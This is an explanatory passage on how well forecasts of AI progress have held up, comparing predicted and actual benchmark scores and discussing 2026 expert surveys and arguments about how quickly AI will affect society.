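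In late 2024, journalists reported that researchers at leading companies thought scaling had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Epoch AI checked this claim against GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on hard mathematics problems. A tenfold increase in compute had usually raised those scores by 14% and 19% respectively. The reports had some basis, since OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time, but people who inferred that AI progress itself would stall were wrong.

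| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, July 2020 | efficiency grows about 1.3-fold a year | about 3-fold |
| Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% |
| Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | 57% on MMLU by June 2022 | 68% |
| Press reports, late 2024 | little more to gain from scaling | pretraining loss stalled at OpenAI, but abilities kept rising |
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent | 74% |
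| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best agents | 81% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | AI might prove substantial theorems on its own before 2030 | it did in 2026 |

Most of the errors in forecasting benchmarks and their inputs were underestimates. The largest came when a new method arrived that wasn't part of the trend, such as Minerva's training on mathematical text with worked steps. Experienced forecasters were still underestimating progress in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that its author had expected progress that year to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be a decent amount faster.

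Not all the forecasts were too low. The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high, and forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were slightly too optimistic about image classifiers that resist deliberate tampering. The sample is also small and biased. Contests tend to use popular benchmarks, which developers then work hard to beat, and people write more about forecasts that missed badly.

Forecasts of how AI performs in real work may err in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of that scenario. Naam found that the scenario's task lengths at 80% reliability were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google found in internal use. So the scenario can look too slow if judged by the pace of research, but too fast if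 judged by the length of tasks AI can do reliably.

### Expert surveys and effects outside the lab

Experts surveyed in 2026 gave much later dates than the trend lines suggest. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast was 2050, assuming that it happens this century. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

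These dates don't directly contradict a one-year time horizon in 2028. The horizon describes self-contained tasks, mostly in software, at 50% reliability. The survey's milestone covers every such occupation, so its date depends on the one that is hardest to automate. Still, the respondents answered before several of the measurements from the second half of 2026, and they may be underestimating the pace of progress, as the contestants of 2021 did.

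Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that better forecasts of capability would not be enough to predict AI's effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so limit how fast those effects arrive. A hospital that adopts an AI system, for example, has to reorganise work, settle who is liable for mistakes and earn patients' trust. They also see a growing gap in capability between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgement.

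One reply is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for the rest of society. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, AI has already had an important effect with little delay. Epoch AI also says that people have adopted AI faster than any earlier technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Faster AI research also wouldn't remove the delays elsewhere. Epoch AI expects that the drugs approved by 2030 were already in development in 2025, because clinical trials take years.
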